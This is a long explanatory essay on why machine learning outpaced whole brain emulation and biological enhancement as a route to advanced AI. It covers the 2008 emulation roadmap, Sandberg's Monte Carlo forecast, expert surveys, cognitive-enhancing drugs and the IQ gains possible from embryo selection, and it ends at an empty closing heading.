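# Why machine learning outpaced brain emulation and biological enhancement as a path to advanced AI

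## The three routes and what each requires

Whole brain emulation, biological enhancement and machine learning are three ways of producing minds more capable than those of people today. Emulation copies a particular brain into software. Biological enhancement raises human ability through drugs, genetic selection, gene editing or implants. Machine learning builds a system by adjusting its parameters until it does well on data or tasks, so nobody has to program its behaviour by hand. Between about 2008 and 2014, a small number of researchers compared these routes, when all of them were far from the goal. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and the most prominent of the group, wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that several paths should get there eventually, but that nobody knew which would be first.

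### Who compared the routes, and why

Much of the work came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Its first major project, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), was a study of the ethics and social impact of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. In May 2007 the institute also held a two-day meeting on emulation with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The main product of that meeting was *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a long technical report that is still the usual starting point on the subject. Artificial intelligence became a major focus only after 2009, when Bostrom's chapter on it outgrew the book he was writing.

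Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation in the United States, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, when MIRI (2013) described its mission as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, had taken up emulation before either institute. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen to wages, population and human values if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write intelligent software.

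These people knew one another well. Hanson attended the 2007 workshop and was a research associate of the Oxford institute. Carl Shulman, while a research fellow at MIRI, wrote a study of embryo selection with Bostrom. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in 2008 about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive, and the book of that debate, which they wrote with colleagues, has several chapters on emulation. Because the group was so small and close, agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though they disagreed on many points.

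Sandberg and Bostrom compared the routes because the order of arrival might matter. *SRG 4*, a summary from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports the book's view that the choice of route could make a large difference even if every route eventually led to similar capabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that their methods for studying such questions were weak, but held that using weak methods is better than ignoring the question when the stakes may be extremely high.

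### Whole brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that has only some of a system's properties, and "emulation" for one that has all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of causes that leads from input to behaviour. This stricter standard is meant to ensure that a brain emulation responds as the original brain would, even in situations that nobody recorded.

Building one takes three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer.

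The scan has to resolve the neurons (nerve cells) and the synapses (the junctions through which they pass signals). In the usual proposal, described in Bostrom's 2014 article, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and the consensus at the 2007 workshop was that the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

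In the translation step, software has to correct the distortions introduced by slicing and imaging, trace each cell from one slice to the next, find the synapses, sort the cells into types, and estimate the numbers the model needs for each. Running the emulation takes a computer with enough memory and speed, a simulated body, and probably simulated surroundings. Hanson thought an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

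The size of a human brain makes every step hard. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of a large review of the field, puts the number of neurons at about 86 billion. The essay describes a simulation that averaged 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. That implies 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron in a real brain, or roughly 260 to 520 trillion in total. Other counts are lower, but it is safe to say there are over 100 trillion.

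This route attracted people despite the numbers because it seemed to need no theory of intelligence. Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the program does. Similarly, someone emulating a brain would need to know how each small part responds to its neighbours, but not how the parts together produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom agree, but add that researchers would still need some understanding of the whole to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

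Brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation, which is that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which finer events make no difference that matters. Computers have such a level, since a programmer can copy a machine's logic operations and ignore the electric currents beneath them. Turbulent fluids have none, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow as well. If brains were like turbulence in this respect, emulation would be infeasible. In an informal poll, most participants in the 2007 workshop guessed that the right level lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell, which is a wide range.

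A connectome, the map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, is therefore only part of what the translation step needs. It resembles a circuit diagram without the component values. Schons explains that a digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse and the time the cell takes to recover after firing. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of these numbers. To set them, researchers have to record neurons in a living animal, whereas the wiring comes from dead tissue. A full model would also have to include hormones and certain cells other than neurons, and rewire itself with experience, as brains do when they learn. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and its connectome has been available since 1986, but there is still no working emulation of the worm.

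The 2008 report predicted that scans would supply most of these numbers. Its successor, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), instead divides the field into neural dynamics, connectomics and computational neuroscience. It treats recording live activity as a separate task, which it gives the same standing as mapping the wiring.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of emulation, a distinction that will matter in the later discussion of values. One behaves like a typical member of the species, and the other behaves like a particular individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. Schons expects the generic kind to come first because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains.

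### Biological enhancement

Biological enhancement starts from minds that already work. *Superintelligence*, a short essay by Bostrom (2009), first lists ordinary means such as schooling, infant nutrition and sleep. It then turns to biotechnology, starting with drugs that improve memory, concentration and mental energy, followed by genetic selection and genetic engineering.

Drugs act on a grown brain and leave its structure largely unchanged, while embryo selection takes place before the brain forms. In IVF, a clinic usually fertilises several eggs. It can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score. A single round can achieve only so much because they must choose among the embryos they have, which are all siblings.

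Iterated embryo selection is a proposal for getting round that limit. Mennen, in *Iterated Embryo Selection*, sets out the procedure:

1. Collect embryonic stem cells from several donors.
2. Turn the cells into sperm and eggs in the laboratory, and fertilise the eggs.
3. Sequence the genomes of the resulting embryos and keep those with the most desirable variants.
4. Turn the cells of the chosen embryos into sperm and eggs, and repeat.

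Each round of iterated embryo selection does the work of a human generation of selective breeding, and no child is born until the last round. The method remains hypothetical. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Shulman with the first description of the method in its present form, in 2009. It identifies the difficulty of making sperm and eggs from stem cells as the main obstacle.

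Even perfect embryo selection would involve a long wait, because the selected genes take effect through the growth of a brain, which takes a pregnancy, a childhood and an education. The person could do adult work after about twenty years, and research later still. With ordinary embryo selection, each generation has to grow up before it can have children, so five rounds would take about a century. The iterated method removes the waits between rounds but not the final one. Hanson pointed out that copies of an emulation, by contrast, can start work at once, without being raised or trained. The same is true of copies of a trained machine learning system.

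Implants, which would connect the brain directly to a computer, might offer perfect recall or fast arithmetic. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom doubts in his book that they could lead to much more. Surgery carries serious health risks. The eyes and ears already deliver information very well, and the bottleneck is probably the brain's own processing. One brain also couldn't simply download knowledge from another, because each stores concepts in its own format.

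### Machine learning

Writers of the period usually called the third route "artificial intelligence", by which they meant something broader than machine learning, the branch of AI that later produced the advances. In 1994, Hanson described it as designing intelligent systems from scratch. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier post in the same series as *SRG 4*, describes it as developing intelligent algorithms by hand, but adds that a human-level system would probably have learning as a central feature.

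The basic idea fits into a small example. Suppose that three flats with one, two and three rooms rent for 300, 500 and 700 pounds a month. A model has to predict the rent, in hundreds of pounds, from the number of rooms:

rent = a × rooms + b

The numbers a and b are the model's parameters. If both are zero, the model predicts zero rent for every flat, so it is off by 3, 5 and 7. A common error measure is the average of the squared errors, here (9 + 25 + 49) / 3, or about 27.7.

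The next step is to find out how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. Calculus gives a slope of about −22.7 for a and −10 for b. Both are negative, which means that raising either parameter lowers the error. So each parameter moves a little way against its slope:

new value = old value − 0.05 × slope

This makes a about 1.13 and b 0.5, and the error falls to 5.5. A second step, with freshly calculated slopes, brings a to 1.64, b to 0.72 and the error to 1.1. After a few hundred more steps, the parameters settle close to a = 2 and b = 1, which fits all three flats. The rule "200 pounds a room plus 100" came from this repeated adjustment, called gradient descent, rather than from a programmer.

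Deep learning applies the same procedure to artificial neural networks, models with many layers of simple units. According to Schons, the leading models in late 2025 had about a trillion parameters. Gradient descent remains practical at that scale because a computer can calculate the slopes for all the parameters together. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared this with evolution, which tests changes through survival, and thought that gradient descent's advantage could grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

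Machine learning needs a model, a supply of data or tasks, a way to measure error and a great deal of computing power. Emulation involves similar arithmetic, since researchers adjust a digital neuron until its output matches recordings. But those recordings must come from living tissue, while a machine learning system can train on any stored data or any task a computer can score.

Neuromorphic AI falls between copying a brain and ignoring it, because it borrows design principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In a 2014 article, Bostrom imagines programmers learning a few more such principles from neuroscience and building them into a system that is not biologically realistic. The line between neuromorphic AI and deep learning is blurred because artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. Schons compares today's language models to aeroplanes,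 which fly without feathers or beating wings.

### Speed and alignment

In the example of the flats, anyone can see that a in the finished model is the price of a room. Nobody can read off what a model with a trillion parameters has learned in this way. The procedure also lowers whatever error its designers chose to measure, so the model would have fitted the three rents equally well if they had been misprints.

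Alignment means making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Older writing used related but broader terms. Bostrom wrote in 2014 of the "control problem", which is how to ensure that superintelligent agents would be safe and beneficial, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used the term "Friendly" AI. Both terms cover whether the outcome is good, whereas a system that faithfully served a reckless owner would be aligned even if the outcome were bad. Alignment also applies less well to the other routes. A sufficiently accurate emulation of a particular person would start with that person's motives. An enhanced human has their own aims and no developer whose intentions could settle what those aims should be, so the practical question is whether other people can trust that person.

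How soon a route can deliver is a separate question from how easily people can align what it delivers. Yudkowsky distinguished creating a mind from making sure that its creation benefits the world. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom likewise treated the date of human-level machine intelligence as unknown, possibly decades and possibly centuries away, and left open whether the consequences would be good or bad. A route that delivers sooner can also be harder to align. In 2014 Bostrom called it undesirable to reach machine intelligence by brute computing force, because this approach could more easily succeed without its builders fully understanding what they had built.

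## 2008 to 2014: forecasts for emulation and machine intelligence

Between 2008 and 2014, researchers mostly used calculations to estimate when brain emulation would arrive, because they could work out how much computation an emulation would need. They had no comparable basis for forecasting machine intelligence, so they mostly asked experts. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote at the start of their 2008 roadmap that emulation was a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

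### The 2008 roadmap

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how finely it copies the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom used an eleven-level scale, adapted from one John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. A level 1 model works like a classic AI program and contains no neurons. Level 2 treats each brain region as a module and records how the regions connect. Each further level adds detail, up to level 11, which simulates quantum interactions within and between molecules.

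Modeling the brain at a smaller scale requires less understanding of how it works but more computing power. Physicists know how molecules behave, so a molecular model would need little new theory but an enormous computer. A model made of brain regions would need much less computing power, but someone would first have to work out what each region does.

Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6 on this scale. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others suspected that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the coarsest level that could capture the differences between individual brains, but that a full emulation probably needed level 6 or finer.

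Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for each level of emulation by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations per part per update and the number of updates per second. A level 5 model divides the brain's neurons into about 10^15 small compartments. At 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10^22 operations a second. They then extended past price trends to find the first year in which $1 million would buy the required computing power. On their figures, the computing power a dollar bought grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

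| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year reached, ordinary computers | Year reached, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons and changing states of synapses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion concentrations inside cells | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
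| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Memory was less of a constraint. They expected $1 million to buy enough memory for levels 4 and 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029. A project with $1 billion could reach each level of processing power about 19 years sooner on the ordinary-computer trend, or 11 years sooner on the supercomputer trend.

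The supercomputer dates look about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. They start from Roadrunner, the Los Alamos machine that reached 10^15 operations a second in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about $100 million elsewhere in the roadmap. At a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years, closing that hundredfold gap in price would take 7.4 years. With that correction, level 5 would become affordable in about 2041 instead of 2033.

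Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 was detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals should be possible one to two decades earlier. This conclusion still holds after the correction, but on the slower trend for ordinary computers, emulating a human brain at level 5 by 2049 would require a billion-dollar project.

These dates cover only hardware, which was the easiest part to extrapolate because the computer industry would improve processors regardless of interest in emulation. Progress in microscopy and image processing depended on research budgets and niche uses. Almost nobody worked on some of the other tasks, such as determining how a synapse functions from an image of it, and Sandberg and Bostrom called these the hardest to forecast. Even so, they thought a lack of computing power or of money for large scanning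 facilities was most likely to hold emulation back. They also saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that the physicist Richard Jones disputed the choice of levels, arguing that an emulation would have to simulate molecules and was therefore infeasible. If he is right that molecules must be simulated, the 2008 table supports his conclusion, since even on the optimistic trend a model of single molecules would not be possible until the twenty-second century.

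Sandberg's own forecast at this time seems to have been near the optimistic end. *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, a journalist's account in Reason of a 2009 Singularity Institute conference, says he believed human brain emulation was 20 years away.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Five years later Sandberg published a more cautious forecast, which covered scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew each uncertain quantity at random, worked out when emulation would arrive, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run, or scenario, has five draws:

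1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on the detailed side of level 5, in line with the 2007 workshop, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how much computing power the emulation requires.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
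3. Draw a future course for the price of computing. Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve to random samples of the historical data, so computing power per dollar grows quickly and eventually levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget first buys the power required.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when large-scale work on scanning begins, and then the time it takes to succeed. The time centres on ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
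5. Draw how long neuroscientists need, from the same starting year, to learn to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Suppose that in one scenario the hardware is ready in 2058. Serious scanning work begins in 2025 and takes 12 years, while the neuroscience takes 25, so scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2050. Emulation still has to wait for the hardware until 2058, and a better microscope would not make it arrive sooner.

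In version 1.2 of the paper, half of the scenarios that reached emulation did so before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates assume that emulation is feasible. It will never arrive if brains are not computable or if scans cannot capture what matters, and Sandberg saw no way to put a probability on that. The dates also leave out the 20% of scenarios in which computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, though Sandberg warned against treating that figure as a serious estimate. Counting those scenarios as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, before allowing for the other ways it could fail.

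Which requirement comes last also affects how much notice people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers would already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone could see that emulating a human brain only required bigger computers. If neuroscience comes last, success could follow a long period of little apparent progress. By then, computers might be powerful enough to run a vast number of emulations at once for $1 million. The number was in the billions in the more extreme scenarios, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those.

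The third draw, the price of computing, strongly affects the forecast. For the year 2100, Sandberg's 90% range for computing power per dollar spanned about 37 orders of magnitude. His choice of historical data also affected the results. Earlier versions of the paper used a different data set, which gave a median of 2059 and quartiles of 2047 and 2074. With that data, computing never became powerful enough in 51% of scenarios, and neuroscience replaced hardware as the most common last obstacle.

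Hanson read an earlier version, with the 2059 median, and objected to the S-shaped curve. He accepted that physics sets limits and that computing prices could fall more slowly. But the curve implied that prices would approach a permanent floor by about 2040, and in many scenarios that floor was too high for emulation ever to be affordable. Growing a mind in a womb would then always be cheaper than building one in a factory, even though evolution is unlikely to have found the cheapest possible design. Hanson thought this wildly implausible. He added that the largest budget in the model never grows, which seemed to imply that the economy would also stop growing.

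Version 1.2 includes a variant with no floor, in which computing power per dollar grows exponentially forever. Any emulation that needs a finite amount of computing then eventually becomes affordable, as Hanson would expect. Yet the median arrival moves later, to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129, because a single exponential curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000. Since the variant changes near-term growth as well as the long-term limit, it doesn't show what removing the floor alone would do.

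One model gave medians ranging from 2059 to 2115 under three treatments of the same input. Sandberg described the output as largely a combination of his own guesses, and thought it was useful for letting others see what followed from different assumptions.

Another forecast from the same year reached a similar date by a different method. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) set out four scenarios for the period to 2063 and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds. The technical question they were least certain about was whether engineers could make tiny probes that record from neurons inside a living brain. The 2008 roadmap relied mainly on scans of dead tissue instead.

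### Estimates for machine intelligence

Researchers did make one estimate for AI similar to those for emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence, so a computer that simulated the evolution of nervous systems might produce it again, and the computation required would be an upper limit on the amount needed to build AI. According to a commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom estimated that the simulation would take between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is what a computer does in a year at one operation a second. The commenter estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years.

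Even this loose limit might be too low. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Without a way to correct for this, he said, nobody could rule out that the estimate was thirty orders of magnitude too low. A figure that uncertain cannot support a date, so most forecasts for machine intelligence came from surveys.

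*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes a poll of attendees at the Winter Intelligence conference, which the authors' institute held in January 2011. The poll asked when machines would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity or social skills. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those present. Their median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Two replies implied that it would never happen.

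Respondents to the conference poll also named milestones that would mean human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. Several named the emulation of an animal, such as a mouse, dog or monkey. Others named an AI that could do AI research as well as a human, or mathematics as well as the best mathematicians. Sandberg and Bostrom described the poll as informal and its respondents as self-selected.

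Müller and Bostrom later ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked 549 people in four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and 170 people replied. One group came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of abilities.

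| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups (medians) | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

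People usually quote the overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance, but the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies, strongly influenced that figure. The median in each of the other groups was 2048 or 2050. The mean of all the replies was much later, at 2081, because some respondents named years centuries ahead. Müller and Bostrom excluded answers of "never" from the averages. These made up 4% of the answers for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance.

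Some of the strongest sceptics may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether non-respondents expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 of them to urge them to reply, and got three more responses. Two came from highly cited authors, who both gave earlier dates than their group's average, but three responses are too few to settle the question.

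Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll, taken at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. That is a harder test than doing most jobs, which may explain part of the gap. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed such forecasts and found that they rarely defined the predicted capability precisely, so it was unclear how to combine them.

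Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience got 42.0%, artificial neural networks, the basis of deep learning, got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3%, and large datasets 35.5%. Nearly a third of respondents chose methods that were still unknown. Neural networks had respectable support, but few people would have predicted from these answers how far they would outpace the other approaches.

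Overall, 29.0% of respondents chose whole brain emulation, but the share was 46% at the AGI conferences and zero among the most cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the AGI conferences and hosted the other, both in Oxford, so the attendees probably included many people who already took emulation seriously. The leading AI researchers who replied evidently did not see it as part of their field's future.

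These surveys covered machine intelligence by any route, including emulation. Their typical 50% dates of 2040 to 2050 are earlier than the median of 2064 from Sandberg's emulation model, which suggests that many respondents expected some other kind of machine to come first. But different people produced the two sets of dates, and Sandberg's model assumes that emulation eventually works.

### Which route would come first

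Hanson thought emulation would probably come before hand-designed AI, because copying a brain seemed to need no theory of intelligence. He also reported that most brain researchers he had met thought emulation was feasible within a century.

An online exchange between Hanson and others included a historical objection to brain emulation. People have often wanted to reproduce something found in nature, but they have rarely done it by copying the small parts without understanding the whole. Usually they learned the principle and then applied it with different materials. One participant could think of no clear example of copying without understanding, and saw no reason to treat intelligence as an exception except the claim that this time the mystery was real.

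Bostrom thought the historical record was more mixed. The first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings, which supports the objection, but people first mastered combustion by copying natural fires. He considered it an open question whether machine intelligence would be more like flight or fire in this respect.

Bostrom did not predict whether emulation or AI would come first, but he was more confident in ruling out emulation than AI within about fifteen years. Emulation required tools that did not yet exist, and he repeated the roadmap's view that they might be available around mid-century. AI had no such list of missing tools. He thought someone could in principle write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, on an ordinary personal computer of the time. He thought it unlikely that anyone would soon have the necessary insight, but he could not rule it out. On this view,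 any machine intelligence that arrived before about 2030 would almost certainly not be an emulation.

He also doubted that the routes would stay separate. Researchers working on emulation would learn how brains compute, and they could use those principles in neuromorphic AI without waiting for a complete copy of a brain. In the book he called this possible, and in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* he said it would probably happen before anyone achieved even a crude, distorted emulation. An effort to make emulation come first could therefore produce AI sooner.

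At the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference, Sandberg and Bostrom asked attendees how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose an emulation or something extremely close to biology, 12 chose a system substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. These answers are statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split. There was more agreement about safety at a 2009 workshop. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that most participants thought emulation would offer a safer route to AGI.

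Much of the disagreement about timing came from a difference that Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in 2008. People could estimate a timescale for emulation from trends in computing and microscopy, but they had no such timescale for AI, so they could not compare when the two would arrive. The lack of a timescale widened the range of possible dates for AI in both directions, and did not imply that AI was far away. Bostrom warned in 2014 that human-level machine intelligence could come much sooner or very much later than the surveys suggested.

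The same difference affected how much warning each route would give. Bostrom described a sequence of emulations from the roundworm to the honeybee, mouse, rhesus monkey and human. After the roundworm, the steps are mostly increases in size, so people could roughly predict what was coming from a working mouse emulation. They would lose that warning if good models of neurons came last, because a simulation that had never worked might then suddenly start working. AI could surprise people even more easily, since a project might fail almost completely until someone supplied the one missing component.

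## 2009 to 2014: forecasts for biological enhancement

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that genetic enhancement could not advance nearly as suddenly as machine intelligence, because children chosen as embryos have to grow up first. Enhancement drugs would avoid that delay, and many students were already taking them by 2008.

### Cognitive drugs

The Nature commentary *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (Greely et al., 2008) cited an estimate that almost 7% of students at US universities had used prescription stimulants to help them study. On some campuses, up to 25% had done so in the past year.

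The usual drugs were Ritalin and Adderall, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. According to Greely and colleagues, they also help most healthy people focus, handle information in working memory and control their responses. Modafinil, a newer drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, kept tired people alert, and in laboratory studies it improved some kinds of self-control even in rested adults. Donepezil, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, could improve memory a little.

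Greely and colleagues expected such methods to achieve much more eventually. They called these methods "disruptive technologies" that could profoundly affect human life in this century, and argued that competent adults should generally be free to use them. But they called for a research programme, because nobody knew how large the effects of the existing drugs were, or whether gains on simple laboratory tasks carried over to real work. They based their expectations more on demand for the drugs and hopes for better ones than on measured gains.

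Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, were more guarded. They described nearly all the unconventional methods, including drugs, gene therapy and implants, as experimental, and warned that many had small effects that still needed replication. Modafinil had raised healthy volunteers' scores on several tests, such as repeating a string of digits forwards and backwards. But it improved working memory most in people who started with low scores, and Bostrom and Sandberg suspected that many other enhancers followed the same pattern. If so, drugs would do least for the ablest people, who would have to improve for this route to produce minds beyond the present human range.

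Even so, Bostrom and Sandberg thought that, with so many methods, it was very unlikely that all were useless or that future research would fail to produce stronger ones. A long list of candidates makes it likely that something works, but is weaker evidence that anything works well. Bostrom and Sandberg also observed that computers had so far increased people's ability to process information more than any biological method had.

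By 2014 Bostrom expected little from cognitive enhancement drugs. In his book he described the effects of existing ones as variable, marginal and generally dubious. Typical reported gains were 10–20% on tests of memory or attention, and it was unclear whether these gains lasted or helped anyone solve real problems.

He doubted that any chemical could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent. Thinking depends on a delicate balance between many processes, and much of the brain's organisation forms in the embryo, long before a person could take a drug. Also, if a simple chemical change made people cleverer without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made it already. This argument doesn't rule out drugs with side effects that would have harmed our ancestors but matter less today. For example, a drug that made the brain burn more glucose would have been a handicap when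 food was scarce.

*SRG 4* reported that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who has studied cognitive-enhancing drugs, would not be surprised if creatine, a common dietary supplement, raised ordinary people's IQ by 3 points.

### The gain from choosing an embryo

Genetic selection was easier to forecast because standard statistics can predict the gain. Bostrom and Sandberg had noted in 2009 that many genetic variants affect intelligence, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation between people, so inserting a few favourable variants would probably achieve little. Embryo selection avoids this problem by using a polygenic score, which combines all the known variants. Like machine learning, the method can work without an understanding of the underlying mechanism. It needs only enough data on which variants accompany higher ability.

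Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Suppose that a couple has n embryos and a clinic predicts the adult IQ of each. The predictions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the couple's average. Choosing the embryo with the highest prediction, instead of one at random, raises the child's expected IQ by

gain = m(n) × s

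Here s is the standard deviation of the predictions among the couple's embryos. The other factor, m(n), is how many standard deviations above average the best of n draws from a normal distribution is.

To find s, start with the whole population, where IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and so a variance of 15², or 225. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that common variants with effects that simply add up account for half of this variance. Siblings share half of their variable genes on average, so only half of the genetic variance appears among the embryos of one couple:

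s = √(225 × ½ × ½) = 7.5 IQ points

With two embryos, m(n) is easy to find. Two random draws from a normal distribution lie 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, and the better one is half that distance, or 0.56, above the mean. The gain is therefore 0.56 × 7.5, or about 4.2 points. For any number of embryos, the formula is

m(n) = ∫ x × n × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Any of the n embryos could be the best, so the formula includes a factor of n. If the best one lies at x, the other n − 1 must all lie below x, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. For ten embryos the integral comes to 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

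| Embryos to choose from | m(n) | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom obtained their figures by simulating 10 million couples. The formula gives the same results.

The gain rises more slowly as the number of embryos grows. The second embryo adds 4.2 points, the tenth adds 0.4 and the hundredth only about 0.03. Gwern explains in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that an extra embryo helps only if it beats all the others. The chance of that is 1 in 11 for the eleventh embryo and 1 in 101 for the 101st. The margin of improvement also tends to shrink, because the bell curve thins out so quickly at the top.

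These gains assume that the clinic knows the effect of every relevant common variant. If a score predicts only a fraction v of the variance in the population, the spread among the embryos becomes

s = 15 × √(v/2)

The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance a score predicts, so a score that predicts 12.5% of the variance, a quarter of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed, gives half the gain. Scores in 2014 were much weaker. Bostrom cited a 2013 study that claimed to have identified 2.5% of the variance. At that level, the gain from ten embryos would be about 2.6 points instead of 11.5.

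The assumption that common variants explain half the variance was also generous, as Shulman and Bostrom recognised when they called 7.5 points an upper figure. Gwern later estimated the share at about a third, which limits the gain from ten embryos to 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites a still later study of siblings that put the share at 14%, which would lower the limit to about 6 points.

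Few couples would have ten embryos. Gwern puts the median in IVF at about five, and selecting the best of five would give 8.7 IQ points under Shulman and Bostrom's ideal assumptions. Some of that gain would be lost in practice, since the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant.

### Iterated embryo selection

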